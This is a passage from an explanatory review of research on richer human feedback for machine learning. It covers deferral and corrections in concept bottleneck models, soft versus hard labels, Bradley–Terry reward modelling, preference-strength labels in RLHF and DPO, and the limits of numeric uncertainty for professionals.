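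A person who can't see a bird's back could also leave the model's prediction alone instead of being forced to give a certain answer. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) trained models to learn when to defer to a person. On CUB, they used the uncertainty marks to simulate fallible people, following Collins and colleagues. Models that could defer to these people on concepts did no better than models that couldn't. Both versions could also defer on the species, to a simulated person who always knew it, so there was less left to gain from deferring on concepts. Still, the result suggests that a model should sometimes keep its own prediction instead of deferring.

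If a model does ask, it matters which concepts it asks about. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) built models that can work with any subset of the concepts. An algorithm started with all 28 CUB concept groups and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal left the model least uncertain. The model was most accurate with six groups, at 76.1%, compared with 75.3% with all 28. Each intervention also helped more when there were fewer concepts, although the researchers assumed that every intervention was correct.

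They then asked 30 people to pick the relevant concepts for 30 birds each. The model did worse with these choices than with the same number of concepts picked at random. People often chose general features like shape and bill length, and rarely chose the colour of the nape or the underside of the tail, which some found hard to understand. The participants were not bird experts, and features that help a person recognise a bird may differ from those that help the model. But the result suggests that people who can choose freely may spend their effort on corrections that make little difference.

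### When corrections are wrong

Someone can also be certain and mistaken. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested this with pictures of fictional robots of two types, which differ in seven concepts such as the shape of their feet. They compared perfect corrections with those of a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time about every concept, and with those of a language model that looks at the picture. The table gives the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model:

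| Concepts corrected | Perfect | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All uncertain ones | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

With the simulated expert, one correction was better than several. The first correction goes to the concept most likely to change the prediction. Later corrections probably often replace concept predictions that were already more than 80% reliable.

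The language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but its corrections made the predictions slightly worse. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the expert's and the language model's answers for that concept, the language model's corrections improved the predictions and the expert's no longer did. A person's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be, and their average calibration probably is too.

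*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models that rely more heavily on their concepts gain more from correct interventions and lose more from incorrect ones.

Bogani and colleagues studied 705 people who either classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or classified birds as one of two sparrow species. Some could change the six concepts a model had detected and see how its prediction changed, before making the final decision themselves. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. In the email task, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%.

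People clearly noticed errors, but their changes didn't necessarily improve the concepts overall. Most of a good model's concepts are correct, so wrongly changing even 5% of those can add many errors. If every change were final, the model would need to have got more than about 13% of the concepts wrong for the sparrows, or 29% for the emails, for people to fix more than they spoiled.

Not every change is meant as a correction. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that only about half of the interventions in its expert study corrected errors. In the rest, experts adjusted features, which the researchers think helped the experts understand how the model behaves. A system that treats every change as the person's belief would misinterpret these adjustments.

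In the sparrow task, people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. The email task showed no such difference (82% and 83%). About a third of the people who could change concepts never did, so the better results for sparrows may partly reflect who chose to make changes. Bogani and colleagues had checked by hand that all six concepts were clearly visible in every sparrow picture, so the task had none of the hidden tails and backs that led Collins and colleagues to ask about uncertainty.

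## When richer human feedback is worth its cost

A CIFAR-10S label took about 18 times as long as a click. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much more a model learns from the label. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022), Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, including Collins, Bhatt and Weller, tried to estimate this for any dataset.

### Counting comparisons

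They treat learning as placing pictures on a map where similar things lie close together. Each class has a centre on the map. A label implies comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z". A picture with the hard label "dog" is closer to the dog centre than to the cat centre, and closer to the dog centre than any picture of a cat is. A soft label of 0.6 dog, 0.3 cat and 0.1 horse also implies that the picture is closer to the cat centre than to the horse centre.

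For n pictures spread evenly over k classes, the numbers of comparisons are

$$T_{\text{hard}} = n(k-1) + n^2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right) \qquad T_{\text{soft}} = \frac{nk(k-1)}{2} + \frac{kn(n-1)}{2} = \frac{kn(k+n-2)}{2}$$

In both formulas, the first term counts comparisons between one picture's distances to different centres, and the second counts comparisons between different pictures' distances to one centre. With 100 pictures and ten classes, hard labels give 900 + 9,000 = 9,900 comparisons and soft labels give 4,500 + 49,500 = 54,000.

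That is about 5.5 times as many, but Sucholutsky and colleagues assume that a soft label over k classes costs k times as much as a hard one, so ten times here. The same money would buy hard labels for 1,000 pictures, which give 909,000 comparisons. But all 1,000 pictures would also have to be placed on the map. The 909,000 comparisons are only 0.2% of those possible among 1,000 pictures and ten centres, while the 54,000 from soft labels are 8% of those possible among 100 pictures and ten centres.

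According to the formulas, soft labels have the greatest advantage over hard labels when there are many classes. With one picture per class, soft labels supply about a quarter of all possible comparisons whether there are ten classes or a hundred, while the share supplied by hard labels falls from 5% to 0.5%. With ten classes, the number of pictures hardly changes the advantage. Soft labels supply 5 times as many comparisons as hard labels for ten pictures and 5.6 times as many for a million.

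So the count alone doesn't explain the researchers' rule of thumb to prefer softer labels for small datasets and harder labels for large ones. Their evidence comes from simulations in which they tried to recover the positions of random points from the comparisons. Soft labels were at least roughly as good value as hard labels when there were few points or few classes. When cost mattered a lot, hard labels became better value as both numbers grew.

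Sucholutsky and colleagues also advise running a small pilot to measure the price and error rate of each kind of label. This seems wise, because their formulas overstate how precise people are. For example, they count a difference between 2% and 1% as a full comparison. To allow for mistakes, the researchers multiply the count by 1 − ε, where ε is the share of comparisons that are wrong. This correction is too lenient, because if half of the comparisons are wrong, the formula still counts half of them even though the answers are no better than coin flips.

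### How soft is too soft?

For a test with real people, the researchers collected over 500,000 judgements on the CIFAR-10H pictures. For each picture, annotators set ten sliders to show how well each class matched. Models trained on these very soft labels usually did worse than models trained on moderately soft ones, such as CIFAR-10H and CIFAR-10S. The main exception was on pictures very unlike the training set, where models trained on softer labels did relatively well.

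Asking about every class looks like a poor use of money. On 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, cross-entropy was 0.46 when the researchers kept only each picture's top two classes, 0.49 with four classes and 0.76 with all ten. On the most unusual pictures, keeping four classes gave the lowest cross-entropy (1.47), compared with 1.57 for two and 1.60 for ten.

They also trained models on small datasets, again scored by cross-entropy:

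| Training labels | 80 pictures per class | 8 pictures per class |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Label smoothing (β about 0.2) | 1.71 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10H | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| Ten sliders | 1.70 | 2.12 |

Soft labels helped, but label smoothing achieved most of the gain. The best human labels beat hard ones by 0.13 with 80 pictures per class but by only 0.08 with eight, although the theory suggests a bigger advantage with less data. This is weak evidence against the theory, because none of the models learned much from eight pictures per class. They scored little better than 2.30, the score of a model that puts 10% on every class.

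*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) suggests that keeping every annotator's answer matters more than the label format. It compares soft labels with hard labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers. With the full set of answers, both gave a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for majority votes. With few annotators per picture, the random hard labels did better than the soft ones. A project that already has several answers per picture can get much of the benefit by keeping the minority answers.

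### How a reward model learns from a choice

When people help train a language model, they usually see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give each response a score, r. It converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

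This is the Bradley–Terry model. The model and the derivation below are standard theory, not results from Collins and Bhatt's group. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on score differences.

Suppose the label gives A a probability p instead of declaring it the winner. Writing d for the score gap, the cross-entropy, which Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use for such labels, is

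$$L(d) = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss has slope σ(d) − p, so it is lowest where σ(d) = p, or d = ln(p/(1−p)). For a 70% preference, the best gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. For a hard choice, p is 1 and the slope is negative at every d, so a wider gap always lowers the loss.

In practice the gap doesn't grow forever, because training stops and the model has to fit other pairs too. Binary choices can also produce the right gap if several people judge the same pair. If seven out of ten choose A, the best gap is again 0.85. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that preference datasets typically contain only one choice per pair. The model then has to learn from similar pairs that people are divided.

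### What "70%" can mean

A 70% preference for A could mean that one person is 70% sure that A is better, or that 70% of people would choose A. People may also use such a number to show how much better A is. These can come apart:

| Pair of responses | One person's confidence | Agreement between people | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer with and without a typing error | High | High | Small |
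| Two conflicting drug doses, judged by people without medical training | Low | Low | Very large |
| Opposite sides of a political argument | Often high | Low | Depends on who is judging |

The Bradley–Terry formula needs the probability of a choice, which is closest to the share of people who agree. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. The CIFAR-10S question about 100 workers similarly asked for a share.

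Liu and colleagues prove that finer answers help a reward model learn from limited data, provided the answers are right on average. If 80% of people prefer A and annotators can answer only "better" (1), "same" (0.5) or "worse" (0), the answers are right on average when 60% are "better" and 40% are "same". They aren't if people habitually round up, as many of the bird annotators did.

If 70% of annotators prefer answer A, a reward model can represent that share as a score gap of 0.85. Even if the share is accurate, the gap, like an averaged label, doesn't show whether annotators are firmly split, and a language model that only maximises the score will always give the majority's favourite. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train several reward models, so that about 70% of them, by weight, score A higher. These groups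 of models matched annotators' shares better than the best possible single reward model that always picks the same winner.

Measuring how much better one response is than another requires a different kind of label. Whitfill and Slocum note that nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling error, or without dangerous medical advice, over one with it. Bradley–Terry therefore gives both improvements the same large gap in score.

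### Asking about more qualities

Collins later studied another kind of richer feedback with a team that included Weller but not Bhatt. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether attribute feedback, in which annotators score several qualities of an output separately, improves reward models for AI-generated images. They used about 5,000 images, each with satisfaction ratings from nine people.

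One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. The others were concept-based models that used up to 12 attributes as concepts, such as whether the image was photorealistic or showed the right objects. The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better, and its labels would also cost less to collect.

AI models supplied all the attribute scores, and people might have scored differently. The design also put attributes at a disadvantage, because the direct model could use anything in its input while the others had to reduce it to 12 scores. The result is therefore better evidence against this way of using attribute feedback than against collecting it.

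However, human scores have produced a similar result for text. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on ratings of helpfulness alone and another on ratings of helpfulness and four other attributes. The first scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, and the second scored 92.4.

Collins and colleagues then built an artificial task in which they knew which attributes mattered. A simple decision tree labelled images good or bad by whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. Here, models trained on those three attributes did better than a model trained only on the final label. Adding more attributes made little difference, and using only irrelevant ones made performance much worse. So attribute feedback can help, but a developer first needs to know which attributes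 people care about.

In a further test, people compared 194 pairs of images on which the direct model and an attribute model disagreed strongly. Three people judged each pair. They preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of votes and the attribute model's in 24.9%, and answered "unsure" in the other 49.5%. A forced choice would have turned those unsure votes into apparent preferences. But "unsure" may have covered both doubt and indifference. When asked which image was funnier, people answered "unsure" in 98.6% of votes, probably because few of the images were funny.

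People took an average of 53 seconds for the overall comparison, 56 for distortion and 13 for funniness. All eight image-quality comparisons together took about 3.5 times as long as the overall one. The researchers had assumed that each attribute would take as long to judge as the overall rating, which would have made the total eight times as long.

The study didn't test soft labels. An attribute score describes a quality of the image and leaves out how sure anyone is about it.

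### Preference strength in language models

More recent experiments have asked how much better one response is. Wang and colleagues had annotators mark the winner as slightly better, better or much better, and coded these as a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. They tried two ways of using it:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(d-m) \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(d)$$

The margin version trains for a wider gap when the preference is strong. The scaled version gives strong preferences more weight, as if those pairs appeared in the data several times. On RewardBench, the margin version scored 91.5, the same score as a version that ignored strength, and the scaled version scored 92.7. The later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the scaled version for its reward models.

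The data are much less useful for studying uncertainty. Annotators couldn't declare a tie, and Wang and colleagues dropped the 22% of tasks where the average preference rounded to zero and the 10% with the widest disagreement. Letting annotators state their uncertainty would have mattered most on those tasks. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that including some ties improved reward models.

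The best case for asking people how strongly they prefer a response comes from Whitfill and Slocum. They collected over 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay to replace one response with another. Annotators reported that these judgements took only 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. They added much less time than the CIFAR-10S questions did, probably because reading two long responses already takes most of the effort.

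Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method can always find the model a person prefers from choices alone. Suppose one model gives better medical advice and another has a better writing style. Two people can make identical choices on every prompt but disagree about which model is better overall, because they care about different prompts.

In a small test, annotators judged responses to three prompts and then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. A method that used the payments picked the annotator's preferred model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. This shows the payments carry information, though the same person gave both the payments and the choice of model.

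The gains were smaller when they trained a full language model on the payments. The model favoured the better response 51.6% of the time, against 51.1% for DPO. Weighted by payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%, but the new method did worse on style (55.6% against 66.7%). This is roughly the desired result if style matters less. The strength labels therefore changed which comparisons the model got right more than they changed its overall success rate.

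Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, found mixed results with human strength labels. They trained versions of Llama, a family of open language models, and had a reward model compare each version's responses with those of a DPO-trained one. The table shows how often each method won on 800 prompts with the 8-billion-parameter model:

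| Method | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|
| Strength margins | 54.8% |
| SimPO, an existing method without strength labels | 58.9% |
| Strength margins, adjusted for response length | 56.6% |
| The same, with a learned uncertainty scale for each prompt | 65.3% |

For a 1-billion-parameter model, strength margins alone won 50.6%, no better than chance. At 8 billion parameters, the largest gain came from the learned scale, which gives some prompts more influence and others less. Khorasani and colleagues estimated the scale from the errors of trial models and didn't ask annotators how sure they were. They warn that it may reflect more than annotators' uncertainty. They trained each method only once, so some of the smaller differences may be luck.

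The human answers themselves may also be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer without having a real opinion. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. The inconsistency skewed answers in particular directions, so adding annotators would not cancel it out. A more precise scale wouldn't help either if people have no opinion to report.

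Developers can get confidence ratings from models instead of people. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes training a larger model on preference labels from a small one. With two Qwen models, using only the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about gave a score of 71.3, compared with 63.2 for all its labels and 61.8 for human labels. This supports using confidence to choose training data, but it weakens the case for paying people to state theirs.

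### When a number is the wrong answer

In *Beyond Quantification* (2025), Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, including Bhatt, discuss how AI systems should convey uncertainty to doctors, teachers and other professionals, and the limits of doing so in numbers. They accept that a figure such as a 70% chance of bacterial infection can be useful, because more tests could settle the matter. But a doctor deciding whether to record signs of possible domestic abuse also has to weigh the patient's safety, the risks of disclosure and what counts as appropriate care. More data might not settle those questions, and reasonable people may interpret the same situation differently.

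The authors worry that a percentage would distract professionals from these judgements and, over time, weaken their ability to make them. In the abuse case, they would have the system suggest giving the patient more time to tell their story. For a student's essay, it could mark which comments depend on contested cultural interpretations. They want professional communities to decide together how systems express such doubts, and to keep revising their approach.

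The distinction is useful for preference data too. A rating such as "I am 70% sure that A is better" makes most sense when the question has a correct answer, such as the right dose of a drug. If two doctors disagree about how to raise suspected abuse with a patient, averaging their percentages leaves out their reasons, which may be what a developer most needs to know.

The proposal is harder to assess because the paper reports no experiment. A doctor still has to decide whether to make the record, and a probability of abuse could inform that decision without settling it. Delacroix and colleagues acknowledge that long group discussions conflict with the usual goal of adopting AI to save time. They argue that the time is well spent in fields like medicine and education, where people need to keep questioning their values anyway.
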